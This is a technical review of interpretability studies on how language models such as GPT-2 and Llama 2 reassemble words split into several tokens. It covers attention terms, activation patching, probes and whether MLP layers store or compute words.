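Bigram counts are an imperfect measure of whether two tokens belong together. Some of the most frequent pairs in English are separate words like "of the", which a model doesn't need to combine, and a head could score well on "the" just by attending to "of". The 0.88 therefore shows only that head 7 favours common neighbours, whether or not they are pieces of the same word. A stricter test would compare pairs inside split words with equally frequent pairs of separate words.

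The term that depends only on the earlier token partly offsets this problem. In head 7, this term is higher for rarer tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68), which lowers the score of "of" wherever it appears. Kamoda's group used frequency as a rough measure of how informative a token is. Word fragments such as `_sap` are normally much rarer than "of", so the term probably also makes the head attend more to fragments.

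The test also covers only pairs of adjacent tokens. In a word like "northeastern", the last token has to gather information from three earlier pieces, two of which aren't next to it. A high affinity between adjacent tokens doesn't show that the first layer can do this.

### Why nearby positions win

Two of the six terms involve positions alone. The one that depends only on the earlier position rises almost steadily from the beginning of the text to the end. A token cannot attend to later positions, so this steady rise favours the most recent ones, whether the current token is the 50th or the 500th. GPT-2 learned this slope in training, while some other models use a method called ALiBi, which builds in a similar slope by subtracting a penalty proportional to distance.

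The term that compares the two positions rises and falls in waves, and it is also high near the current token. When the researchers added both terms and applied the softmax, the weight concentrated on nearby tokens and the more distant waves almost disappeared.

Kamoda and colleagues checked this on real text by recording the attention from position 500 in passages from OpenWebText. In head 7, the average weights looked much like the prediction from the position terms. In head 1, they differed from the prediction, which was that the token would attend mainly to itself. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to the head's affinity scores, which range over about 150 points, while its position comparison covers only about 40. Averaging over many passages hides what happens between any particular pair of tokens, so the check supports the preference for nearby positions better than the preference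 for related tokens.

LayerNorm divides each embedding by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which removes nearly all of the difference in length between the embeddings of rare and common tokens. Without this division, rare tokens would get stronger scores, positive or negative, because their embeddings have a higher variance and are therefore longer.

LayerNorm has the opposite effect at the first position, whose position vector has an exceptionally high variance. Without LayerNorm, the score there would be negative. LayerNorm divides it by a large number, which brings it close to zero. That is high compared with the surrounding scores, so the layer in effect gives the first token extra attention. The researchers suggest that this makes the first token an attention sink, a place where a head can put weight that isn't needed elsewhere. In long texts, the slope can raise the scores of nearby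 tokens above that of the first token, which then receives less weight.

### Other ways of encoding position

All of this describes one layer of GPT-2, a small, old model. Kamoda's group argues that one layer may show much of the mechanism because GPT-2 has only 12 layers. But the six terms depend on GPT-2's separate position vectors. Many newer models, including Llama 2, have none and instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The type of position encoding also seems to affect how many layers detokenization takes, since Busigin and Pinter found that it is spread over more layers in models with learned position vectors than in rotary models.

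Rotation doesn't favour nearby tokens by itself. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for any query and any distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance. A rotary model therefore still has to learn queries and keys that produce a preference for nearby tokens. This is good reason to doubt Kamoda and colleagues' suggestion that the preference may be unsurprising in these models because the designers fix the rotations before training.

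One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B has learned to attend to the previous token, whatever that token is. Heads of this kind rely on the fastest rotations in the model's rotary position encoding, which turn by one radian per token. A query and key that line up when they are one token apart are out of line when they are two apart.

In a rotary model without bias terms, such as Llama 3, only the token–token term would remain in the first layer, and it would include a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Kamoda's method could not separate the preference for nearby tokens from the preference for related ones, because both would be part of that one term.

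Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a decomposition of a four-layer rotary model that splits each weight matrix into many simple parts, only a few of which the model needs on any given input. In one layer, a single part of the query matrix and a single part of the key matrix together produced the attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had it, while removing other query parts made no visible difference.

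The two parts matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so this model's preference for recent positions is almost always active, at whole words as well as fragments. Bushnaq and colleagues did not examine split words. It remains open whether other parts of the same matrices add a preference for tokens that belong together.

### How much attention do split words receive?

Weights show which tokens a head would favour, but not how much attention the pieces of a word receive in a real sentence. Kaplan and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 7B. They ran all 5,571 two-token words from 1,000 Wikipedia documents in context and recorded the average attention from the last token to the first at each layer. For comparison, they recorded how much attention single-token words gave to the token before them.

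In the first two or three layers, the last token of a split word attended strongly to the word's earlier tokens, and the attention weight then fell by up to about 90%. Words of three and four tokens followed much the same pattern as two-token words. Single-token words showed a similar curve, but with a clearly lower early peak and higher values afterwards. The steep drop for split words would be expected if the model combines the pieces early and then makes little further use of them.

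The results for individual layers are more mixed. Counting layers from zero, attention to the preceding token was higher for split words in layers 1 and 2, and higher for single-token words in layer 0 and layers 3 to 17. After that, the order varied, with attention higher for split words in layers 18, 21, 25, 27, 29 and 30. Kaplan's group suggests that by then the model is preparing its prediction and attention matters less. Every difference except the one in the last layer is statistically significant, but with thousands of words even a tiny difference would be.

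Llama 2 and GPT-2 may divide this work differently across their layers. GPT-2's first layer contains heads that favour a word's other pieces, whereas in Llama 2 the extra attention to those pieces begins in the second layer. However, the Llama 2 7B result averages over the 32 heads in each layer, so it could hide a single head that starts earlier.

The comparison also doesn't separate word assembly from frequency. The pieces of a split word form one unit, but they also occur together more often than most single-token words and their neighbours do. If common pairs such as "of the" showed the same early peak, frequency would explain it just as well as word assembly does. The experiment did not include such pairs, so it has the same gap as the bigram test on GPT-2.

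A high attention weight also doesn't prove that a head passes on anything useful, because the weight only scales a value vector, and value vectors differ greatly in size. Kamoda and colleagues cite a finding that in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the value vector at the start of the text is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head can therefore put most of its weight there and contribute almost nothing.

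Neither their analysis nor Kaplan's measurements account for value vectors, which matter in Llama 2. Busigin and Pinter found that swapping attention patterns between split words in that model changed almost nothing, while swapping the value vectors carried nearly all of attention's effect. The patterns may still matter, because if the last token attends to the piece before it in both words, the two patterns are nearly the same and swapping them changes little.

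### What turns the process off for whole words?

Researchers had noticed attention heads that join subword tokens before the term "detokenization" came into use. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) built translation models in which attention weights can be exactly zero, which makes it easier to see what each head does. In the first encoder layer of their English–German model, one head usually attended only to the current token. When that token was part of a split or hyphenated word, the head often spread its weight over two or three of the word's pieces. It kept 99.09% of its weight within the current word.

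Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found comparable heads in the lower layers of Llama 2 7B. They measured what each head contributes to the residual stream instead of its attention weights, which avoids the problem with value vectors. A subword-merging head had to meet two conditions in at least 70% of cases. At the later tokens of a word, more than half of its influence had to come from earlier tokens of the same word. At the first token of a word, its total influence had to be at most 0.005%. They separately counted heads that simply follow the previous token. The merging heads were among the most important in their layers at later tokens of a word, and almost inactive elsewhere.

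Some heads therefore stop gathering when a word is already whole, but researchers have not yet found how from the weights. Kamoda and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. In their analysis, the preference for nearby positions applies at every token, although a single-token word such as "table" needs nothing from the token before it. They leave finding the "switch" that would turn off the process to future research.

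The softmax restricts how such a switch could work. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. The current token also can't turn the head down by lowering all the scores equally, because the softmax cancels any amount that is added to every score. Anything that depends only on the current token adds such an amount, so the six terms include none of this kind. To switch off, a head has to move its weight to a position where it does little harm.

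The head in the translation model moves its weight to the current token, while a head in Gemma 7B uses a special marker at the start of the text instead. In "I'm", which Gemma receives as `I | ' | m`, this head attends from `m` to the apostrophe. At every other token in the example, it attends to the marker. The head attends to the previous token only when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise defaults to the marker.

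The extra attention to GPT-2's first position could serve as a similar default target. But in long texts, nearby tokens score higher than the first position, and those are the tokens that a whole-word token would need to avoid attending to.

GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a leading space is a clue that the current token begins a word, as in `_table` but not `iens`. But a rule based on the space alone would fail for names, because `_Einstein` also starts with a space and head 7 still ranks `_Albert` first.

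Attention may not switch completely between split words and single-token words. In Kaplan's measurements, single-token words also attended more to the preceding token in the early layers than in later ones, though less strongly than split words did. The model may routinely copy some information from the preceding token and rely on its MLP layers to respond only when the two tokens form a known word.

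## Which steps in the early layers cause the whole word to appear?

Attention weights alone can't show which steps cause the whole word to appear. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to look for those steps, mainly in Llama 2 7B. Patching the attention and MLP parts of the same early layer had the largest effects.

### A score for assembled words

For Llama 2, the researchers used 8,933 words that have a single-token form. They score each artificial split by its canonicity, the cosine similarity between its late hidden state and that of the intact word:

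$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{30}_{\text{last}}(\text{split word}),\; h^{30}(\text{single token})\right)$$

A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The researchers count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of the 32 layers and layer 30 is the second-to-last. They avoided the last layer because it reshapes the state to predict the next token.

Canonicity also predicts how closely the model's output after a split word matches its output after the intact word. The top next-token prediction was the same for 78% of splits in the fifth with the highest canonicity (average 0.97), compared with 24% in the fifth with the lowest (average 0.65). Across all splits, higher canonicity went with lower KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities (rank correlation −0.86).

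Some words have more predictable continuations than others, which might explain part of this correlation. But two splits of the same word can also differ sharply. `_sh | own` has a canonicity of 0.96, and the model continues it with "in", "on" and "below", just as it continues "shown". `_show | n` has a canonicity of 0.29, and the model's top continuation is "ights", as if the "n" had begun the word "nights".

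### Pairs that share one token

Busigin and Pinter then matched the splits into pairs that share one token. In each pair, the model assembles one word well and the other badly, with a difference in canonicity of at least 0.30.

In 6,409 pairs, the two words share the last token. For example, `po | or` scores 0.91 and `err | or` only 0.48. Both runs start with the embedding of `or` at the last position. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so its output there is the same in both runs until attention brings in information from the first token. Whatever makes `po | or` score higher than `err | or` must therefore reach the last position through attention.

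In another 6,254 pairs, the words share the first token, as in `fo | lder` (0.94) and `fo | od` (0.51). The hidden states at `fo` can't depend on later tokens, so they are the same in both runs, and attention has the same information to copy. It could still copy different amounts, because `lder` and `od` produce different queries. But the researchers found that the output of layer 1 attention at the last token was nearly the same within a pair, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. The difference between "folder" and "food" must therefore come mostly from how the model processes the last token.

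The design takes success and failure as given, so it can show where in the network the difference arises but not why Llama 2 assembles `po | or` so much better than `err | or`.

### What the patches changed

For each layer in turn, the researchers copied one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed run, and let the remaining layers finish as usual. They then measured the similarity $s$ between the final result and the intact form of the successful word. In the example, they compared the patched run on `err | or` with "poor", not with "error". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

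$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}$$

Patching layer 1 attention in pairs with the same last token raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful runs reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap.

| Output copied at the last token | Pairs with the same last token | Pairs with the same first token |
|---|---|---|
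| Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| MLP layers | at most 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

Patching anything before layer 1 had no effect in the pairs with the same last token, and patching attention in later layers had little effect. This fits the attention weights Kaplan and colleagues measured in the same model, where split words began to attend more strongly to their earlier pieces in the second layer.

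If attention wrote a general signal that a word had been assembled successfully, copying its output from `fo | lder` should have helped `fo | od` too, but the right-hand column shows only 1%. In the opposite direction, putting the failed run's attention output into the successful run lowered the similarity only from 0.94 to 0.92. So the attention output depends on which token came first and contains almost no information about whether the word will be assembled successfully.

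The evidence on the MLP layer is a little less direct. Its output at `lder` may combine `fo` with `lder`, as Busigin and Pinter conclude, or it may contain information about `lder` alone, which later layers combine with `fo`. Either kind of output would push `fo | od` towards "folder". Their control used the MLP output from an unrelated word, which closed 12% of the gap, so it can't separate these possibilities. A better control would use the output from another word that ends in `lder`, such as "holder".

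The pairs with the same last token help supply this missing evidence. In these pairs, the MLP outputs can differ between runs only because of what attention moved from the first token, and copying the layer 2 MLP's output still closed 28% of the gap. At least some MLP output therefore depends on both tokens. Canonicity also fell when the researchers removed or rescaled the layer 1 MLP's output at the last token.

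Both patches changed the model's predictions as well as its hidden states. After the attention patch, the model's top prediction matched its top prediction after the intact form of the successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. The MLP patch raised the match rate from 1.9% to 26.8%. The successful splits themselves matched in 60.4% of cases. Patching in attention or MLP outputs from unrelated words raised the match rate by at most one percentage point.

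Neither patch closes the whole gap, partly because each changes only one component in one layer. The patched run on `err | or` also still has "err" at its first position, so later layers can still read the wrong piece. Copying the last token's entire hidden state closes 60.5% of the gap when done after layer 1 and more than 80% when done after layer 2.

### Is this step specific to split words?

Attention routinely copies information between neighbouring words, so a large effect in layer 1 might be unrelated to assembling words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter applied the same attention patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token form, so they compared the late hidden state of each patched run with that of the run they had copied from. On this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences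 and 50.8% for split words.

The result also makes frequency an unlikely explanation, though the earlier studies of attention could not rule it out. A tokenizer that has a token for "poor" almost never produces `po | or`, so Llama 2 will have seen that sequence in training rarely, if at all, and much less often than "the cat".

But "the" and "a" change the meaning of "cat" very little, so comparing them is an easy test. "Hot dog" and "the dog" would be a harder one, because "hot" changes what the last word refers to. If the patch had a large effect with this pair, the same step would probably help assemble fixed phrases.

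### Three heads and a weak signal

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the layer's 32 heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so the heads evidently work together. The rest of the 53% attention effect is spread in small amounts across the other 29 heads.

Head 27 writes nearly the same vector in both runs when the first tokens in a pair match (cosine similarity 0.998), but not when they differ (0.144). Its output therefore depends almost entirely on the first token and hardly at all on the token that receives the output. This is consistent with the finding that value vectors carry nearly all of the effect.

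The outputs of the three heads point slightly towards the input embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. A cosine of 0.053 is an angle of about 87 degrees, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the similarity is still larger than chance would give. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in either direction. Words for which the heads' outputs point further towards the embedding also tend to have higher canonicity, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

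Busigin and Pinter describe the output as a small nudge towards the word that the MLP layer uses to assemble the word. But if only a small part of each vector points towards the word's embedding, the useful part may be the rest, which could identify the first token in a form that the MLP layer can use. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Removing only the component that points towards the embedding would test them directly.

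### Words in more than two pieces

In a two-token word, the first token is right next to the last, but in longer words its information has further to travel. To test these, the researchers paired words of three to six tokens that differ only in the first token, such as `_ant | ic | ipa | tion` and `_part | ic | ipa | tion`, and copied the last token's whole hidden state from one word to the other after each layer. For two-token words, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. Three-token words needed about three more layers, but each further token added less than one, and even six-token words reached 80% by layer 6.

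The distance from the differing token to the end of the word matters, as well as the word's length. In three-token words, the patch reached 80% at layer 3 when only the middle token differed and at layer 5 when the first token differed.

Information from the first piece could reach the last token directly through attention, or the middle tokens could relay it. To find out which, the researchers replaced the hidden state at a middle token in a successful run with the one from the failed run. Both runs have the same token there, so the two states can differ only in what they have picked up from the first piece. Canonicity at the last token fell, so the middle token had been relaying some of that information.

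Each middle token does this in a window of two or three layers that starts about one layer later with each successive token. The second token has its largest effect at layer 2 in both three-token and five-token words, so the timing depends on the token's position in the word, not on how many tokens follow.

A head that attends one token back can move information by one position per layer. If the model relied only on such heads, each extra token should require another full layer. After the third token, each one adds much less than that, so some information must move more than one position per layer. The relays can also partly replace one another. Corrupting all the middle tokens of a five-token word at once lowers canonicity by at most 21%, which is 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting them separately. In three-token words, which have a single relay, the largest drop is 9%.

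A 21% drop is larger than it may seem, because canonicity never gets close to zero. For two-token words, it is about 0.95 in a successful run and 0.43 in the unpatched failed run, so replacing the word completely would lower it by about 55%. If canonicity has a similar range for longer words, the relays account for more than a third of the possible drop.

The patches swap whole hidden states, so they can't show what information the middle tokens pass on. That information may be a partly assembled word, like the "Lay" that Mehta and colleagues read at the middle token of "Layla". They found such partial words in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

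### The same steps in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests in eleven other models. They first patched the hidden state at the first token, layer by layer. This has an effect only until attention at the last token has finished reading from that position, so the layer where the effect fades marks the end of the reading. They then patched MLP outputs from failed runs into successful ones and recorded where this did damage. In every model, the damage peaked during or just after the layers where attention reads the first token.

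The number of layers varied much more. The table's fourth column gives the share of the gap that the last token's hidden state has closed after layer 1. The last two columns give the first layer at which it has closed at least 80%.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | After layer 1 | 80%, two tokens | 80%, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
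| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |
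| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |

The researchers put detokenization at 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary positions and at 5 to 10 in models with learned position vectors. No other feature they compared divides the models in the same way. GPT-J and OPT 6.7B have similar sizes and use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J reaches 80% at layer 1 and OPT at layer 10. GPT-J and GPT-Neo also share their training data, the Pile, but the gap between them after layer 1 is just as large.

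The division is clean only when one counts layers. As a share of the network's depth, layer 7 of 48 in GPT-2 XL comes earlier than layer 3 of 16 in Pythia 1B. The gap in canonicity between successful and failed splits also differs between models. The researchers required a gap of at least 0.30 for Llama 2 but accepted 0.05 for GPT-Neo, so the same percentage can represent very different changes.

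Kamoda and colleagues found that the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 already attends more to nearby tokens and tokens that belong together. The first two layers of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL may also gather information from a word's tokens, even though the result for both models is only 2.3%. The patch leaves the failed run's first token in place, and later layers can undo the change if they keep reading from it.

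Busigin and Pinter suggest that the split occurs because a rotary head can single out the previous token within one layer. A model with learned position vectors would first have to work out from two absolute positions that the tokens are neighbours, which might take several layers. They have not tested this explanation.

Other work supports the part about rotary heads. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* proves that, for texts up to any fixed length, a rotary head can put arbitrarily close to all of its attention weight on the previous token. Urrutia (2025) found in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* that restricting which rotation frequencies the heads can use controls how well a transformer does on purely positional tasks. Neither result shows that learned position vectors need more layers.

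BLOOM does not fit the hypothesis well. Its ALiBi encoding also gives attention direct access to relative distance, yet for four-token words BLOOM is as slow as GPT-2 XL. The researchers think that ALiBi marks position less sharply than rotary encoding does. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends on how precise a model's access to relative position is, rather than on whether it has access. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would show whether the encoding is the cause.

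### Predicting failure from layer 2

If the early layers largely decide the outcome, the hidden state there should already show whether a word will succeed. The researchers tested this with a simple probe. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early hidden states of each group, and used the direction between the two averages:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

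The further a new hidden state lies along $\hat d$, the more likely the word is to succeed. On layer 2 states from Llama 2, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the AUROC dropped to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

A direction found on isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. It became less accurate in deeper layers, where the last token carries more information from the surrounding text. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

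These figures come from the clearest cases, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of splits, which a practical warning system would also have to classify. No word had splits in both the training and test data, but different words can end in the same token. If words that end in a lone `n` or `d` usually fail, the probe could score well just by recognising those tokens. Holding out last tokens as well as words would show how much the probe relies on this.

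### Why other methods find the word later

In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state closes 80% of the gap by layer 2, but Patchscopes works best on states from layers 5 to 7, and the logit lens finds the most words around layer 15. The choice of words can't explain why the patching result comes so many layers before the logit lens peak, since both experiments artificially split words that have a single-token form. Word length can't explain it either, because even six-token words passed 80% by layer 6.

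Activation patching and the logit lens require different things of the hidden state. With activation patching, the researchers change the state after layer 2, run the model on to layer 30, and then compare the result with the intact word. The state at layer 2 therefore has to contain enough information for the next 28 layers to build the word's representation. The logit lens tests the state before those layers process it, and counts the word as found only if the state at `or` already matches the input embedding of "poor" better than any other embedding in the vocabulary.

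Patchscopes falls between the two. Later processing can help, but only if the bottom layers can use a state from the middle of the network. The experiment also used words with no single-token form, so its best layers can't be compared directly with those from the other two results.

The word's identity is therefore mostly settled in the first few layers, and the state comes to resemble the word's own embedding later. The patches show that by layer 2 the last token holds most of the information that separates "poor" from "error". Much of the work may still remain at that point, so if "detokenization" means the finished representation, the patching result could make assembly look earlier than it is.

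An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that later layers can use a word before it becomes readable. They gave Llama 3.2 3B questions spelled out in single characters and used a form of the logit lens to look for the original tokens. They could recover only about a quarter of the tokens in the early layers, and most of the others appeared much later. Removing the recovered tokens' directions from the early layers onwards made the model do much worse on the questions, but starting the removal after most tokens had become readable made little difference. In this model, most tokens become readable after the layers that matter most for the answer.

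### Other words, languages and models

Busigin and Pinter had to leave out rare words, technical terms and many names, for which detokenization probably matters most. Feucht and colleagues found that information about the pieces of such words fades at the last token in the early layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that something similar happens with these words. Their finding doesn't show that heads 24, 27 and 28 are involved. One could test this by patching layer 1 attention between two naturally split words and checking whether Patchscopes returns a different word.

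Canonicity is also only a standard internal to the model. In English, models can handle unusual splits well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance on 20 benchmarks when the researchers split the text at random. A low score for an isolated word therefore doesn't mean a chat model will misunderstand the sentence containing it.

This tolerance is weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested random splits in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B, and it fell further in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. The models may be worse at assembling words in those languages, but scores on whole tasks can't show which step fails, and all of the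 patching results are for English.

No one seems to have independently repeated the patching experiments yet. The closest to a replication is another test by Yang and colleagues, who blocked attention between the characters of the same original token in the first five layers. This made the tokens harder to recover in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The result supports the role of early attention in models that Busigin and Pinter did not study, but it adds no evidence about the MLP layers.

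Models may also differ in the structure of the representations they produce, even if they all gather subword information with attention and combine it with MLP layers. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) compared combined subword representations with those of whole words, layer by layer. They sorted five model families into three groups, which they think probably reflect different ways of combining the pieces.

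The largest of the twelve models has 7.1 billion parameters. Mehta and colleagues read assembled words out of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is several times larger, but did not test which components had assembled them. Within Busigin and Pinter's range, size seems to have little effect on depth, since all three Pythia models reach 80% at layer 3. But Busigin and Pinter's score tracks each model's progress across its own gap between failure and success, so it doesn't measure whether larger models assemble more words. They probably do, at least for text split into single characters. Yang and colleagues found that in both the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the larger models recovered more of the original tokens in the early layers and lost less accuracy.

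## Do MLP layers look words up or compute them?

In Llama 2, early attention brings information about `po` to the position of `or`, where MLP layers combine it with the information already there. The MLP layers might contain something like a dictionary, in which `po` and `or` together select a stored entry for "poor". Or they might compute a representation from the two pieces, without a separate entry for the word.

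A model must store some connections between tokens and words, since no rule derives the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling". It is an open question how the weights store these connections. One neuron or one layer might supply the whole word in a single step, or many neurons in several layers might build it up.

### Why adding the pieces is not enough

Names show the difficulty most clearly. In 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. One of their examples uses two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Suppose that attention has added a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname, and that the next step $f$ is linear. Then

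$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides add up the same four name vectors. If $f$ gives basketball players a positive score, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan also counts as a basketball player, whoever they may be.

The same holds for pieces of words. A linear score that accepts `_ta | ble` and `_sh | own` as words must also accept at least one of "taown" and "shble". Attention does little to solve this problem, because once a head's attention weights are set, it only adds vectors.

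An MLP layer has the nonlinear step that this requires, and a single neuron is enough for a single name. Let $m$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; m + j - 1)$$

gives 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan and everyone else. It acts as an AND gate, and it can then add a vector for Michael Jordan to the residual stream.

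A network with one such neuron for every name and word would be a perfect lookup table, but it would soon run out of neurons. Models seem to get around this limit through superposition, representing more features than they have neurons. Each feature uses several neurons, and each neuron is part of several features. Six neurons taken three at a time, for example, give 20 combinations. Features can then interfere with each other, because two that are active together can resemble a third. Words suit superposition well because only one word ends at any given position.

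Early work on detokenization found signs of both arrangements. Elhage and colleagues described single neurons in their modified models that respond to particular token combinations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary Pythia models and found that early layers represent compound terms such as "social security" through combinations of neurons, each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases. Neither paper worked out how the neurons detect these token combinations.

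### Evidence for stored words

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLP layers hold the inner lexicon. They build on a view of MLP layers as memories, which starts from the fact that the output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, v_k$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is how strongly neuron $k$ responds to the input $x$, and $v_k$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. On this view, the neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the input, and $v_k$ is the value stored under that key.

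If the layers store words in this way, their output should resemble the word. The researchers checked this by applying the logit lens to the output of each MLP layer instead of the full hidden state, using words they had misspelled so that the tokenizer would split them. For 70% of the words, the output of at least one MLP layer matched the embedding of the intended word. (The paper's introduction gives 85%.) The match usually came a few layers before the hidden state resembled the word, as expected if the MLP layers add the word to the hidden state.

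They then tested whether these outputs matter. In words split before an ending, such as `eat | ing`, they used the logit lens to find MLP outputs at the ending that decoded to the whole word. Such outputs occurred in only about 5% of layers, or one or two of Llama 2's 32 layers for each word. When they set these outputs to zero, the share of words recovered from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

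This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the logit lens both to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the result. The hidden state is a running sum, so its match with the embedding of "eating" is also a sum, with one term for each layer's addition. The researchers removed the terms that pointed most clearly towards "eating", which would have lowered the match even if the model made no use of them.

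A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. The researchers asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names were split into two tokens, and again removed the MLP outputs that the logit lens decoded as the country's name.

| Country's name | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| One token | 95% |
| Two tokens | 88% |
| Two tokens, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
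| Two tokens, MLP outputs carrying the name removed | 41% |

Removing the MLP outputs that carry the name lowers performance by 47 percentage points, compared with 14 for removing random ones. This is good evidence that the model uses the outputs that carry the name. However, these outputs may cluster at depths where removing any MLP output does more harm than usual. A stricter control would use the same depths but remove outputs that do not carry the name.

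Even a perfect control would not show whether the MLP layers look up the country's representation or compute it from its two pieces, because removing a computed result would do just as much damage as removing a stored entry.

### Does a smooth response rule out a lookup?

Busigin and Pinter reach the opposite conclusion from an experiment on the second layer of Llama 2 (layer 1 in their numbering). They multiplied the MLP layer's output at the last token by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4 and measured canonicity, the similarity between the final result and the intact word. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, the normal strength, and then declined. Scaling the output at the first token made almost no difference.

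The curve has no plateau, nor the sudden jump one might expect from a dictionary, which either finds an entry or doesn't. Busigin and Pinter take this to rule out accounts based on discrete key–value retrieval, including that of Kaplan and colleagues.

The inference doesn't follow, because the experiment scales the MLP layer's output after the nonlinear step, when any retrieval has already happened. Suppose the layer is a perfect dictionary that has found the right entry and returned a stored vector $v$. The experiment then adds $\alpha v$ to the previous state $a$, and the similarity to the target changes smoothly with $\alpha$ whatever produced $v$. A made-up two-dimensional example shows this, with $a = (4, 3)$, $v = (2, -3)$ and a target that points along the first axis.

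| $\alpha$ | $a + \alpha v$ | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1.5) | 0.96 |
| 1 | (6, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (8, −3) | 0.94 |
| 3 | (10, −6) | 0.86 |
| 4 | (12, −9) | 0.80 |

This dictionary is completely discrete, yet the curve rises to a peak at normal strength and then falls, much as the real one does.

In the real experiment, 29 more layers process the state before the measurement. They could have turned a gradual change into a sudden one, for instance by not responding to a word below some threshold of strength. The smooth curve suggests that they don't, but it doesn't show how the second layer obtained its output. Averaging over many words could also hide jumps that occur at a different strength for each word.

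A more direct test would gradually weaken the attention output that enters the MLP layer, one word at a time, and measure whether the MLP output fades with it or holds steady and then collapses. Even a gradual fade would rule out only a very strict, all-or-nothing kind of lookup. The neurons in these models respond by degrees, and $g_k(x)$ in the weighted sum above can take any value, so a memory of this kind could also fade gradually.

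Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon rather than a strict dictionary. It combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer, which is compatible with a smooth response.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for setting an MLP layer's weights so that it stores a chosen list of facts, with a capacity that grows as fast as information theory allows. The constructed layers work inside a transformer, and swapping one for another changes the transformer's stored facts. An ordinary MLP layer can therefore behave as a lookup table, but the paper doesn't show that trained models store words this way.

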